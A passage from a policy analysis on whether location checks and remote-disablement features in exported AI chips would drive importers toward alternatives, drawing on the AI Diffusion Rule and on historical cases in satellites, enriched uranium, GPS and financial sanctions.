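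Rhodium explained why China could not fill the gap in early 2025. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips and SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, makes them. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it exposes each layer several times on older machines, which produces more defective chips. Huawei also relied on Korean suppliers for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, until the United States restricted those sales in December 2024. Huawei was building data centres abroad, mostly in the Middle East and North Africa, but none had the hardware for AI.

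Fear of a cutoff can increase sales when buyers have no other supplier. The press reported the planned memory restrictions six months before they took effect, and Rhodium says this gave Huawei ample time to stockpile. Such stockpiling doesn't reduce the supplier's revenue, although it may reduce its leverage.

McGuire's claim describes the market of 2026, which is changing. Rhodium cites a *Financial Times* report that SMIC had raised the share of working chips on its line for Huawei's AI processors from 20% to 40% in about a year. That alone doubles output without more silicon wafers or a new factory. Rhodium expected further growth for as long as foreign engineers kept servicing SMIC's machines.

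How far importers can hedge depends on which power the supplier wants. A location check needs only a firmware update, so buyers would face it while they still have few alternatives. Remote disablement would take much longer. By an estimate Ansari cites, even if work started now, enough chips would not have licensing blocks until 2032 to 2034, and nobody can tell from today's market what alternatives buyers will have by then.

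A lack of alternatives also gives importers more reason to create some, as Clayton and his co-authors' model predicts. Alexander Capri of the National University of Singapore told Tom's Hardware that American policy is now about "building dependence and reliance on America". A government that agrees with Capri might start paying for alternatives years before they work well.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

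Importers that can't leave their supplier can still object to its terms. In 2025, several of them objected to an export rule that did not require any kind of shutdown switch, which suggests that licences and quotas may alienate buyers more than chip features do.

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, to take effect that May. It divided the world into three groups:

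- Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely.
- Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained unable to buy them.
- All other countries faced limits. Each company could receive about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year, or the equivalent, without a licence. Each country could receive up to 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with Washington.

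Large American cloud companies with trusted status could exceed these limits, but they could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country and no more than 25% in the whole group.

*The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) reports that India and Israel complained about being left out of the favoured group. The rule also split the European Union by putting Poland, Austria and the Baltic states in the middle group. Rhodium thought some of the caps defied market logic and might soon be obsolete. It warned of "diplomatic turbulence" if governments came to regard computing power as a right. But it expected Nvidia and the American cloud companies to be part of even the boldest sovereign plans, including the €109 billion of private AI investment France had announced.

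Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wanted to keep the three groups and repair them. They would have moved the whole EU, Israel and Switzerland into the favoured group, raised India's limit, and told other countries that they could earn promotion. They considered the alternatives worse:

- Strict licensing for every country would give buyers a strong incentive to support Chinese chipmaking, if that became their only route to a reliable supply. Japan and the Netherlands might also stop cooperating on controls against China.
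- Repeal without a replacement would please industry, but smuggling would continue and Washington would give up its leverage.
- Separate deals with dozens of countries would overwhelm the officials who had to negotiate them.

On this account, a refusal to sell is enough to make importers hedge, whatever the chips contain.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. It did not formally remove most of the rule until 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For those eighteen months companies could not be sure which parts still applied, and in March 2026 the administration withdrew a planned replacement. Kevin Wolf, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Tom's Hardware that existing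 business continued much as normal but nobody could plan, because a company might build a data centre and learn a week or a year later that the country was under embargo. Some firms held back, while others hurried to build before the rules changed again.

The rule that replaced it was also abrupt. Besides requiring licences for the five countries named earlier, it covers data centres anywhere that rent computing power equivalent to about 760 H100s or more to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had maintained since 2009 that its export rules did not apply to renting out computing power remotely. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".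 Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that the government imposed all this without advance notice or public comment. BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), that they had never seen this before.

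These events show that export rules alone can anger importers and make planning difficult. They are weaker evidence that importers will leave. Southeast Asia attracted more than $55 billion of investment in 2025, during the confusion. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that when the November rule named Singapore as a diversion risk, the government defended the country as a "trusted international business hub" and contacted American officials to review the details. But that was a first response, and a search for other suppliers would take longer to see.

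No one can yet compare the anger over quotas with the anger a real switch would cause. A government can repeal a quota, as happened here, but it cannot remove a mechanism from chips it has already exported. Unstable rules should also make importers more afraid of a switch, because the rules determine when the supplier would use it. An importer that has watched Washington reverse itself repeatedly has good reason to raise its estimate of the risk of a shutdown.

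### Why verified chips might sell more widely

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that verifying where chips go would let the United States keep selling to honest buyers without broad restrictions. Otherwise, it must either refuse sales wherever smuggling is likely, which encourages honest buyers to invest in Chinese technology, or sell freely and let smugglers supply China. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, makes a similar case in *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling* (2025), calling the bill essential to the "aggressive diffusion" of American AI technology. Inspectors could not currently track the chips themselves. The United States has one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era of 'trusted trade'*.

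Suppose, for example, that a fifth of the chips sold to some country end up in China, and Washington will tolerate losing 1,000 chips a year this way. It can then allow sales of 5,000 a year. If location checks cut the diverted share to 2%, it can allow sales of 50,000 with the same loss. But it could also keep the cap at 5,000, which would reduce smuggling to 100 chips a year and give the buyers nothing in return for accepting the checks.

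The argument is hard to reconcile with McGuire's. If buyers have no alternative, broad restrictions send few of them to China, so verification can win few back. The Action Fund answers that China cannot yet meet world demand, but that restrictions still speed up China's own efforts and push other countries to explore alternatives. That is plausible, but in saying so the Action Fund concedes the critics' main premise, that importers respond to the prospect of losing supply.

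### Conditional export controls

The most detailed plan for rewarding secure chips comes from Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, proposed in 2025 to amend the Diffusion Rule's allowance of 1,700 chips per company. A smuggler could set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars, and each one could receive about $42.5 million worth of chips a year without a licence. The amended system would work as follows:

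1. The Bureau of Industry and Security lowers the allowance to 200 chips per company per year in less trusted countries and suspected smuggling centres, including India, Malaysia and Singapore.
2. The bureau publishes security goals and leaves chipmakers to decide how to meet them. A chip must either allow regular checks that it has not moved to a forbidden country or become much less useful if it has. The protection must also be hard to remove, or show signs of tampering.
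3. A chipmaker applies for a "High Security" certificate for a particular model and has to prove that the protection works. Location checks could qualify 60 days after the rule's publication, and mechanisms that slow the chip after ten months.
4. If the bureau and its partner agencies approve, the certificate covers every identical chip, so officials do not have to review each shipment.
5. Companies in the listed countries can buy up to 1,700 certified chips a year without a licence, but still only 200 uncertified ones.
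6. The exporter reports regularly on whether the protection still works, and the bureau can withdraw the certificate if it fails.

A smuggler seeking 17,000 uncertified chips a year would have needed ten shell companies under the old allowance and would need 85 under the new one. Chipmakers would have a commercial reason to develop better security, which they would not have under a simple ban. Burga cites as a precedent a 2016 exemption from export rules for data with strong enough encryption. All the major American cloud providers now offer services that meet the standard and advertise that they do.

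Burga presents the plan as a tightening of controls, and it would have been one for importers. A Malaysian company that could already buy 1,000 ordinary chips would have had to buy certified ones to get the same number. Burga mentions that a different version could relax controls overall but does not propose it, and would exclude China and Russia from any relaxation because they might defeat the protection. The same certificate could also cover chips that qualify through location checks alone and chips that need an operating licence the issuer can revoke, which is remote disablement. An importer would need to know which kind it was buying.

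The November 2026 rule abolished the allowance that Burga wanted to amend, according to the investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). The rule also abolished a programme under which approved foreign data centres could receive more chips if they could verify that the chips had stayed in the country. Burga had called that programme the most concrete example of a conditional control so far.

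### What buyers have received in return

Washington sometimes relaxes its controls. Since 10 July 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) has let the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there buy advanced computing equipment without a licence. The stated basis is the two countries' May 2025 agreement on AI cooperation, so the case is better evidence for the value of a diplomatic deal than of a secure chip. In January 2026 Washington also eased controls on some sales to China itself. The conditions in the Federal Register included screening of remote users and a cap on shipments at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

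The November rule is a harder test for the argument, because it dealt with the smuggling that location checks are meant to stop. According to Morrison Foerster, it exempts buyers in the five countries that are headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. A Malaysian cloud company cannot qualify for that exemption by tracking its chips. Two weeks after the rule, Nvidia announced that it would make tracking compulsory for such companies anyway.

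Buyers in much of the world now have little to gain from verification. Poland needed no licence for AI chips before 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have required one for purchases above its caps, but that rule has ended. The Chip Security Act would still require verification for advanced chips exported to any foreign country, so a Polish buyer would have to accept the checks without gaining any access it lacks today, although the checks might make a future licence requirement less likely. The Foundation for American Innovation also welcomes the possibility that a firmware update could locate GPUs exported years ago, whose owners never agreed to tracking when they bought them.

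### Where the two sides expect different results

Much of this dispute concerns things that outsiders could measure. The critics and their opponents should expect different results in at least five places:

| What to measure | If shutdown powers drive hedging | If they matter little |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on domestic chips | Jumps after a law or serious proposal for remote disablement | Follows industrial plans and refusals to sell |
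| Which buyers hedge most | States on poor terms with the supplier, and operators of critical services | States with money and an established chip industry |
| Response to a comparable foreign chip | Many buyers switch even if it costs more | Buyers switch only for a better price or performance |
| Price of chips with tracking or a switch | Lower than for the same chip without it | The same, or higher where it makes a licence easier to get |
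| Exports after verification begins | Stay flat or fall as buyers leave | Grow as the supplier raises its caps |

The last row needs careful interpretation because exports could also stay flat if buyers were content but the supplier never raised its caps. Anyone testing the argument would have to record what both the government and buyers did.

Nvidia's new requirement may give some early evidence about tracking, though none about disablement. If tracking deters buyers, the non-US neoclouds that must accept it should start buying a smaller share of their chips from Nvidia than American companies operating in the same country. The comparison would be misleading in the five countries where foreign companies now need export licences that American ones do not, but more reliable where neither group needs one.

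## What importers did after earlier technology controls: satellites, nuclear fuel and navigation

No country has yet imported AI chips with a known shutdown switch, so the closest evidence comes from older technologies. The United States once dominated the supply of commercial satellites, enriched uranium and satellite navigation, and its allies depended on all three. In each field, Washington held some power over its customers, and some of them built an alternative. It is harder to establish whether they did so because of that power and how much influence Washington lost.

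### Commercial satellites

The State Department licenses American arms exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR. In 1996 the government moved commercial communications satellites from ITAR to the Commerce Department's milder rules. The same year a Chinese rocket crashed with an American-built satellite on board, and engineers from two American firms helped review the failure. The Defense Department concluded that the engineers had very likely led China to the real fault in its rocket. In response, Congress put the satellites and all related equipment back under ITAR in March 1999, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007).

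The change was aimed at China but affected every buyer, because ITAR still applies to a part after it is exported. A European builder that used a single American connector needed US government permission to re-export the finished satellite. No other country controlled re-exports in this way, according to *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), a review for Congress by the Departments of Defense and State.

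Delay seems to have worried customers more than refusal. The State Department denied fewer than 1% of ITAR applications between 2003 and 2006. American companies nevertheless told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the rules had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales over those years, mainly because approvals took so long. The agreements that let American engineers discuss technical details with foreign customers took more than three months on average to approve. A satellite operator that misses its launch date loses revenue, so it may prefer another supplier even if it expects Washington to approve the sale eventually.

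In 2001 the French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, announced versions of its satellites without any American parts subject to ITAR, and marketed them as "ITAR-free". The *Semi-Annual Launch Report* (2010) of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains that buyers could launch them on cheap Chinese rockets and avoid waiting for American licences. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency paid part of the development cost, according to Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008).

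A Chinese rocket launched the first of these satellites in April 2005, six years after the rule change. According to *China Launches New Communications Satellite*, Thales was still the only Western builder with such a product line in July 2007. Astrium, Europe's other large builder, kept buying major subsystems from American suppliers.

In 2004 ESA and national agencies began a quieter, longer-lasting programme, paying European firms to develop the electronic parts that satellite builders had been buying from the United States. By early 2013, according to SpaceNews, ESA was spending about €10 million a year on this, and a part commonly took ten years to develop. The American share of the electronics in an average European satellite had fallen from 75% in 2006 to 60%, and Japanese suppliers had picked up about a third of the difference. An average satellite contained about €10 million of these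 electronics, so American firms were losing roughly €1.5 million per satellite.

### How much market share the satellite rules cost

Estimates of the American loss vary widely because they measure different things. The first three rows below come from the Air Force study, and the last row comes from an American industry association's figures in Flight International.

| What is counted | US share before | US share after |
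|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all satellites, including government ones | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) |
| The same, in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) |
| New orders for communications satellites | 75% (ten-year average) | 45% (2000) |

The revenue figures rise and fall with the American government's purchases, which export rules hardly affect. The count of all communications satellites includes Iridium and Globalstar, two fleets of small, mostly American-built satellites launched in the late 1990s. A count of only geostationary satellites, the large ones that stay above a fixed point on the equator, avoids both problems and shows a fall of 10 percentage points.

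Even that figure probably overstates the effect of the rules. Satellites are counted at launch, typically two or three years after they are ordered, so most of those launched between 1999 and 2001 were ordered before the rules changed. Yet the American share in those years had already dropped from 72% to 66%, and only the remaining 4 points of the decline came later. New orders show changes sooner and look much worse for American builders, who received 13 in 2000 against 16 for European builders, but those figures cover a single year. The State Department also blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*.

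Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, makes the fullest case against blaming ITAR for the fall in the American share of satellite revenue. The share fell most just after the telecoms crash of 2000 and 2001, when several satellite companies went bankrupt. It recovered to 69% in 2013, while the strict rules were still in force. Two years earlier, William Reinsch, a former export-control official, had described the lost share as "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). But Hoffner relies on the same type of revenue figure, so government orders may explain part of the recovery.

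Individual contracts give better evidence that the rules drove away some friendly customers. The 2006 Space Review essay *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that Arabsat, an Arab satellite operator, left its usual American builder in 2003 mainly because it feared licensing delays. Telesat of Canada also chose a European satellite to avoid the paperwork. The essay estimates that ITAR had cost American builders $2.5 billion to $6 billion since 1999. At least half of that came from lost Chinese orders, which resulted directly from the restrictions on China and so are weak evidence of hedging by other countries.

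In a later survey for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), 128 organisations said that export controls had helped create foreign competitors. Some reported that foreign customers would pay more to avoid an American supplier. These respondents wanted lighter rules, so they had a reason to emphasise the harm. Overall, the evidence suggests that ITAR caused a modest loss of sales and a lasting European effort to replace American parts, but not the collapse the industry described.

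### What happened to American control over satellites

The 2012 review concluded that strict controls led foreign builders to stop buying American parts, which "reduces U.S. insight" into other countries' space programmes. Two government departments accepted this concern, which critics also raise about AI chips, but they did not try to measure the loss and were asking Congress for more flexible rules.

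The controls on sales to close allies gained Washington very little. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7% without conditions and 4% with conditions, and it refused or returned 0.3%, or about six licences. The extra value from controlling each sale (*g* in the first section) was close to zero, so even a small loss of customers could leave Washington with less oversight overall.

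The "ITAR-free" satellites were less independent of American rules than their buyers thought. In 2013 Thales announced that American suppliers had been misclassifying parts since about 2000 and that the parts had been subject to ITAR all along, SpaceNews reported. One supplier, Aeroflex, agreed to an $8 million penalty for violations between 1999 and 2009 that included unlicensed exports of electronics, according to Scoop's *State Department Concludes Settlement of Export Violations*. Thales had already dropped the product line. An importer that seeks a neutral AI chip could also find that American rules apply to it, as Huawei did in 2020.

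A defence law for 2013 allowed the government to loosen the rules, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014. Under the plan in the 2012 review, foreign builders could normally re-export a satellite without a licence if American parts made up less than a quarter of its value. A satellite going to China would still need a licence if it contained even one specially designed American connector, and the US government would refuse that licence by default. Hoffner points out that this left in place the main reason for buying an ITAR-free satellite.

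The hedging continued after the reform. The European Commission's *Technological Non-Dependence* describes spending of €20 million a year on critical space technologies from 2023, and a total of €120 million by the end of 2027. SpaceNews had predicted in 2013 that the components programme would be hard to reverse because small European firms depended on it. Foreign companies still advertise products as ITAR-free, according to CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*. A new White House policy gives the State and Commerce Departments until mid-December 2026 to update their space export rules.

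### Enriched uranium

Most nuclear power stations run on enriched uranium, which contains a higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does. Until the 1970s the American government was the only supplier of enrichment to the non-communist world, according to *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), a law article. Its exports came with safeguards, which were inspections and accounting to check that nobody diverted the material to weapons. The United States therefore used its control of a scarce input to oversee a dangerous technology, much as compute governance would.

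In mid-1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing long-term enrichment contracts because it had run out of capacity. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that signed and pending contracts covered reactors totalling about 364,000 megawatts, some 44,000 more than the commission's plants could serve. The pending requests included 78 from abroad and 15 from the United States. The commission made exceptions for Egypt, Israel and Iran to honour political commitments in the Middle East. A West German or Spanish electricity company could conclude that the shortage was real but that exemptions depended on politics.

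The order books stayed closed for about five years. Even customers with existing contracts carried most of the risk, because they had to commit to fixed purchases over ten years. In the summer of 1978, Washington offered a more flexible contract under which the government and the buyer shared the risk. An official explained this arrangement at a 1979 briefing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear exports.

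The plans for two European enrichment companies, Urenco and Eurodif, came before the American halt, so the halt cannot have caused either project, although many accounts link it to their rise. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to create what became Urenco in the Treaty of Almelo, signed on 4 March 1970, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear group. France launched Eurodif with several partners in 1973. In February 1974 a British minister was already telling Parliament about talks between the two groups (Hansard, 1974).

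The American monopoly itself probably led to the founding of Urenco and Eurodif, much as Hirschman would have expected. Public Citizen, a campaign group, describes Urenco as part of a European effort to escape the monopoly, and says that France set up Eurodif after being excluded from Urenco. The oil shock of 1973 also made governments want more nuclear power, and therefore more fuel. The halt more likely helped the new companies by sending them customers, since the 78 foreign requests, for 75,000 megawatts of reactors, needed another supplier.

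The alternatives were expensive and took years to build. Eurodif's plant in southern France began production in 1979, and at full output it used about as much electricity as three large reactors produce. Nuclear Engineering International dates the end of the American monopoly to the 1980s, when both European companies had built up their capacity. A second supplier did not protect every importer. Iran, for example, bought a stake in Eurodif but never received any enriched uranium from it.

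### Tarapur and the 1978 Act

In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which gave importers a new concern. The Act barred nuclear fuel exports to any country without recognised nuclear weapons unless that country accepted international inspection of all its nuclear sites. The condition applied to existing agreements after a grace period of about two years.

India was the hardest case. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for thirty years to Tarapur, a power station near Mumbai with two American reactors. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a different reactor, and refused to open all its nuclear sites to inspection after the Act passed. President Carter approved more fuel in 1980 over the NRC's objections, and the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let the shipments go ahead. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over the supply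 and that the existing inspections at Tarapur would continue.

France stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur plant in 1993, after adopting the US demand for inspection of all nuclear sites. China then supplied the fuel, followed by Russia. Indian engineers had meanwhile developed a substitute fuel containing plutonium, which the safeguards were meant to keep out of weapons. India kept Tarapur running and never accepted inspection of all its sites.

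In 1979 NRC staff wrote that Europeans saw American policy as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive" and might rely less on the United States. Another memo that year in the NRC files lists four enrichment contracts that the United States had lost in West Germany and Spain. But the customers had cancelled or delayed the four power projects that the fuel was for, so the lost contracts are poor evidence of hedging.

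### What happened to American influence over safeguards

The United States lost the ability to set conditions alone, but the safeguards survived. The International Atomic Energy Agency carried out most of the inspections, and it could inspect a reactor no matter who had sold the fuel. France, West Germany and other exporters had joined the United States in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India's test. In 1992 the group adopted full inspection as a general condition of supply. The customers that left the United States therefore mostly moved to suppliers that later imposed similar rules.

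Nuclear fuel is the best precedent for compute governance surviving a loss of market share, but the outcome depended on the new suppliers, Urenco and Eurodif, which belonged to American allies that also wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If importers of AI chips turn to China instead, the United States may find it much harder to agree on common checks. There is also no international inspectorate for AI chips.

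The European hedge also did serious damage to non-proliferation, because it created a second source from which enrichment technology could be stolen. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for a Dutch contractor on Urenco's centrifuges in the early 1970s, took the designs home. They became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The American halt did not cause the theft, since Khan got access through a project that began before 1974.

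The United States eventually became dependent itself. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), it has had no plant able to produce highly enriched uranium, which weapons and naval reactors use, since it dismantled its old ones. It has been drawing on existing stocks and has now ordered a pilot plant. Breakthrough Journal's *Don’t Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* traces the decline of American enrichment to the decision to stop supplying allies. That is probably only part of the explanation, since the American plants also used an older process that centrifuges made uncompetitive.

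### Satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a network of American military satellites whose signals anyone can use for free. During the 1990s the US military deliberately made the civilian signal less precise, so positions could be wrong by up to 100 metres. This policy, called selective availability, is the closest of the three cases to remote disablement, because it made receivers that people around the world already owned less accurate.

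European governments wanted their own satellite navigation system for several reasons. In *The Politics of Galileo*, a history of the European project, Lembke describes a race for market share and strategic independence that began after civilians gained access to GPS and wars broke out near Europe's borders. ESA's *Why Europe needs Galileo* calls independence the chief reason and dates European interest to the early 1990s. President Chirac of France warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they abandoned the project, according to The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*.

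China also started early, approving its BeiDou system in 1994 and launching the first satellites in 2000. The project therefore predates the 1996 incident often given as its origin, in which the Chinese army supposedly lost track of its own missiles near Taiwan because the Americans had interfered with GPS.

In May 2000 the White House ended selective availability, the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals, and civilian accuracy immediately improved to within about 20 metres. According to CSIS, one reason was fear that the policy made other countries doubt American reliability and encouraged them to build rival systems. Washington therefore gave up a power partly to stop importers from hedging, which is very close to what critics now recommend for AI chips.

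It did not work, and in March 2002, less than two years later, the European Union (EU) decided to fund Galileo, even though Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy secretary of defence, had written to all 15 EU defence ministers to argue against it. Aviation Today (2002) reported that Germany, which had opposed the project, changed its mind because it saw "considerable political, strategic and economic importance" in a European system.

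The concession removed one grievance for Europeans who feared dependence on GPS, but it barely reduced that dependence. The White House said in its announcement that the United States could still deny GPS signals to a particular region if American security required it. The satellites also kept the ability to degrade the civilian signal everywhere, so a later president could have ordered that again. The American military still ran the system.

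The Defense Department gave a firmer assurance in September 2007, when it decided that its next generation of GPS satellites would not have the feature at all. The decision happened to come when Galileo was easiest for Europe to abandon, because the plan for private companies to help finance it had collapsed that spring after they failed to agree on terms. EU governments instead decided late in the year to pay for the whole system with public money. Even an assurance built into the hardware therefore failed to stop the project, although Europe had by then spent years on the design and put a test satellite into orbit.

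Galileo began offering services in December 2016, more than fourteen years after the decision to fund it. The Independent had reported an expected cost of €3.4 billion, but the EU had spent roughly €10 billion by 2020. BeiDou reached global coverage in 2020. Both systems had benefits unrelated to a GPS cut-off, including contracts for domestic industry and signals that foreign armed forces did not control. Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo*, an insider's account, gives strategic independence and technological leadership as the deciding reasons for Galileo.

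The United States gave up a power over GPS, but that did not stop hedging that was already under way. We cannot tell from this case whether an earlier or more complete concession would have prevented it, since the Americans never offered to share control of the system. The case also leaves out the many countries, such as Canada and Australia, that used GPS throughout the 1990s and never built a global system of their own, because the risk did not justify the price.

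The only control Washington lost was the ability to deprive an opponent of satellite navigation by switching off GPS alone. It had no information about users to lose, because GPS receivers send nothing back. In a letter that TerraDaily quotes, Wolfowitz warned of a more specific problem. Galileo planned to use some of the same frequencies as a new American military signal, so jamming Galileo in a war could also jam American forces. The two sides settled this in 2004 by agreeing to keep the signals apart. Washington had failed to prevent a new supplier from emerging, but it protected its main military interest by negotiating with that supplier.

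### Comparing the three cases

All three histories involve well-known alternatives that were eventually built, so they make hedging look more common and successful than it is. They are more useful as a guide to how long hedging takes. The first ITAR-free satellite reached orbit about four years after its announcement, Eurodif took about six years to start production, and Galileo and BeiDou took fourteen and twenty-six years to reach global coverage. On Ansari's figures, licensing blocks would need five and a half to eight years to reach enough AI chips, which is about enough time for a project like Eurodif but too short for one like Galileo. Advanced chips probably belong with the slower projects, because a competitive supplier needs a design firm, a leading-edge factory and software that customers will use.

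| | Satellites | Enriched uranium | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What importers feared | Licensing delays and vetoes on re-export | Dependence on one supplier, then closed order books and new conditions | A weaker or missing signal in a crisis |
| What they built | ITAR-free satellites and European parts | Urenco and Eurodif | Galileo and BeiDou |
| Did plans come before the American action? | No, for the ITAR-free line | Yes, both companies predate the 1974 halt | European interest and BeiDou predate the end of selective availability |
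| Time needed | 4 years for a satellite, often 10 for a part | About 6 years for Eurodif's first production | 14 years for Galileo, 26 for BeiDou |
| Known cost | About €10 million a year from ESA for parts | The output of about three reactors to run Eurodif's plant | Roughly €10 billion for Galileo by 2020 |
| Other causes | Telecoms crash, industrial policy, access to Chinese rockets | Oil shock, national nuclear programmes | Industrial policy, military independence |
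| Did American control weaken? | Yes, through less insight into foreign programmes, but the ban on China held | Yes, over the terms of supply, but inspections continued | Yes, over denial of navigation, but not over its own military signal |
| Did relaxing the control stop the hedging? | No, European spending on parts continued | Not clearly, since flexible contracts came after rivals were under way | No, both projects went ahead |

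## What sanctions and supply squeezes did to dependence: payments, rare earths and gas

Supplier states did cut customers off in bank payments, rare earths and natural gas, whereas buyers of satellites and users of GPS mostly feared a cut-off that never happened. Some of the customers who were cut off changed what they bought within a year, but Europe kept relying on Russian gas for more than a decade after two winter stoppages.

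### Swift and its rivals

Swift, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment instructions between banks. It does not move money, but a bank that loses access struggles to pay or receive money abroad. Swift says it has no authority to decide on sanctions and follows EU law. It disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks in March 2012 and reconnected many of them in January 2016, after Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme. In May 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal despite European protests. That November Swift suspended some Iranian banks again, citing the stability of the financial system, although the EU had not restored its own sanctions.

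Swift (2022) announced that it had disconnected seven Russian banks on 12 March 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine, and it removed more that June. Some banks kept their access so that Europe could still pay for Russian gas, which made up about 40% of the EU's supply, according to *Global Finance* (2022). The EU's dependence on Russian gas therefore limited how far it could use its own power over payments.

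Russia had prepared for this in 2014, when its central bank created a messaging system called SPFS. The annexation of Crimea had brought the first sanctions that year, and European politicians were discussing excluding Russia from Swift. OFAC's *Sanctions Risk for Foreign Financial Institutions that Join Russian Financial Messaging System* (2024), an alert from the US Treasury's sanctions office, describes the system's purpose as reducing the effect of sanctions. China launched CIPS, which settles payments in yuan, in October 2015, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *RMB globalization grows with expanding CIPS business* (2025).

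Both systems are still far smaller than Swift. The figures below come from Swift (2025), FXC Intelligence (2026) and Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026).

| | Swift | CIPS | SPFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Carries payment messages | Settles yuan payments | Carries payment messages |
| Institutions | More than 11,500 (2024) | 1,791 (March 2026) | 573 (June 2026) |
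| Traffic | 53.3 million messages a day (2024) | About 36,000 transactions a day (March 2026) | Fell 11% in 2025 |

The traffic figures exaggerate Swift's lead over CIPS, because one payment can involve several messages and many messages aren't about payments. A fairer comparison is with CHIPS, the American system that settles most cross-border dollar payments. CHIPS handles about $2 trillion a day, according to the political scientist Daniel McDowell in the Mercatus Center interview *Dan McDowell on Bucking the Buck*. CIPS averaged the equivalent of $133.5 billion a day in March 2026, its busiest month, which is about 7% of the CHIPS figure.

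CIPS's growth has also slowed. It handled 175 trillion yuan in 2024, 43% more than the year before, but China Daily puts the 2025 total at 180.2 trillion, a rise of 3%. Many CIPS transactions still depend on Swift messages, as FXC Intelligence notes, so it would not fully protect a bank that Swift had disconnected.

Another 18 foreign banks joined SPFS in 2024, bringing the foreign membership to 177, Interfax (2025) reported. That June the EU barred its banks from using the system outside Russia, and in November OFAC warned that it might impose sanctions on any foreign bank that joined. Total membership has since fallen from 584 to 573. Russia's central bank has kept the membership list secret since 2022, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ban or the warning drove members away. The bank attributes the drop in traffic to a temporary move by several large banks to another of its systems.

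Washington also lost some information because of the exclusions. After the September 2001 attacks, it gained access to Swift's data, which covers payments in every currency, including many that no American bank handles. When a Russian bank sends its messages through SPFS, Swift has no record of them. Critics predict a similar loss for AI chips. The loss in payments has stayed small because few banks outside Russia have joined SPFS.

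### Who moves away from the dollar

Banks that settle dollar payments must obey American law, no matter which network carries the payment messages. A country that wants to escape this power must therefore use fewer dollars. The number of countries under American financial sanctions programmes grew from 4 in 2000 to 21 in 2020. McDowell has studied how governments responded.

*The Anti-Dollar Gold Rush*, a chapter of McDowell's *Bucking the Buck* (2023), uses a statistical model to link sanctions to central banks' gold holdings. Gold is harder to spend than dollars, but no foreign government can freeze gold in a country's own vaults. Between 2008 and 2020, central banks in countries under sanctions, or at higher risk of them, bought more gold each year than those in other countries, according to OMFIF's *Geoeconomics will loom large in reserve manager decisions* (2023). This suggests that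 the threat of sanctions alone can lead governments to hedge, but doesn't prove it, because a government on bad terms with Washington may also distrust the dollar's value or simply prefer gold.

Russia responded more strongly as sanctions became harsher. After the sanctions of 2014, it bought gold faster but kept its US government bonds, despite threats to sell them. In April 2018 Washington imposed much harsher sanctions on about a dozen major Russian companies. By the end of that year, Russia had reduced the dollar's share of its foreign-exchange reserves from about 45% to 20%. The share of its exports to China paid for in dollars fell from about 80% to 30%.

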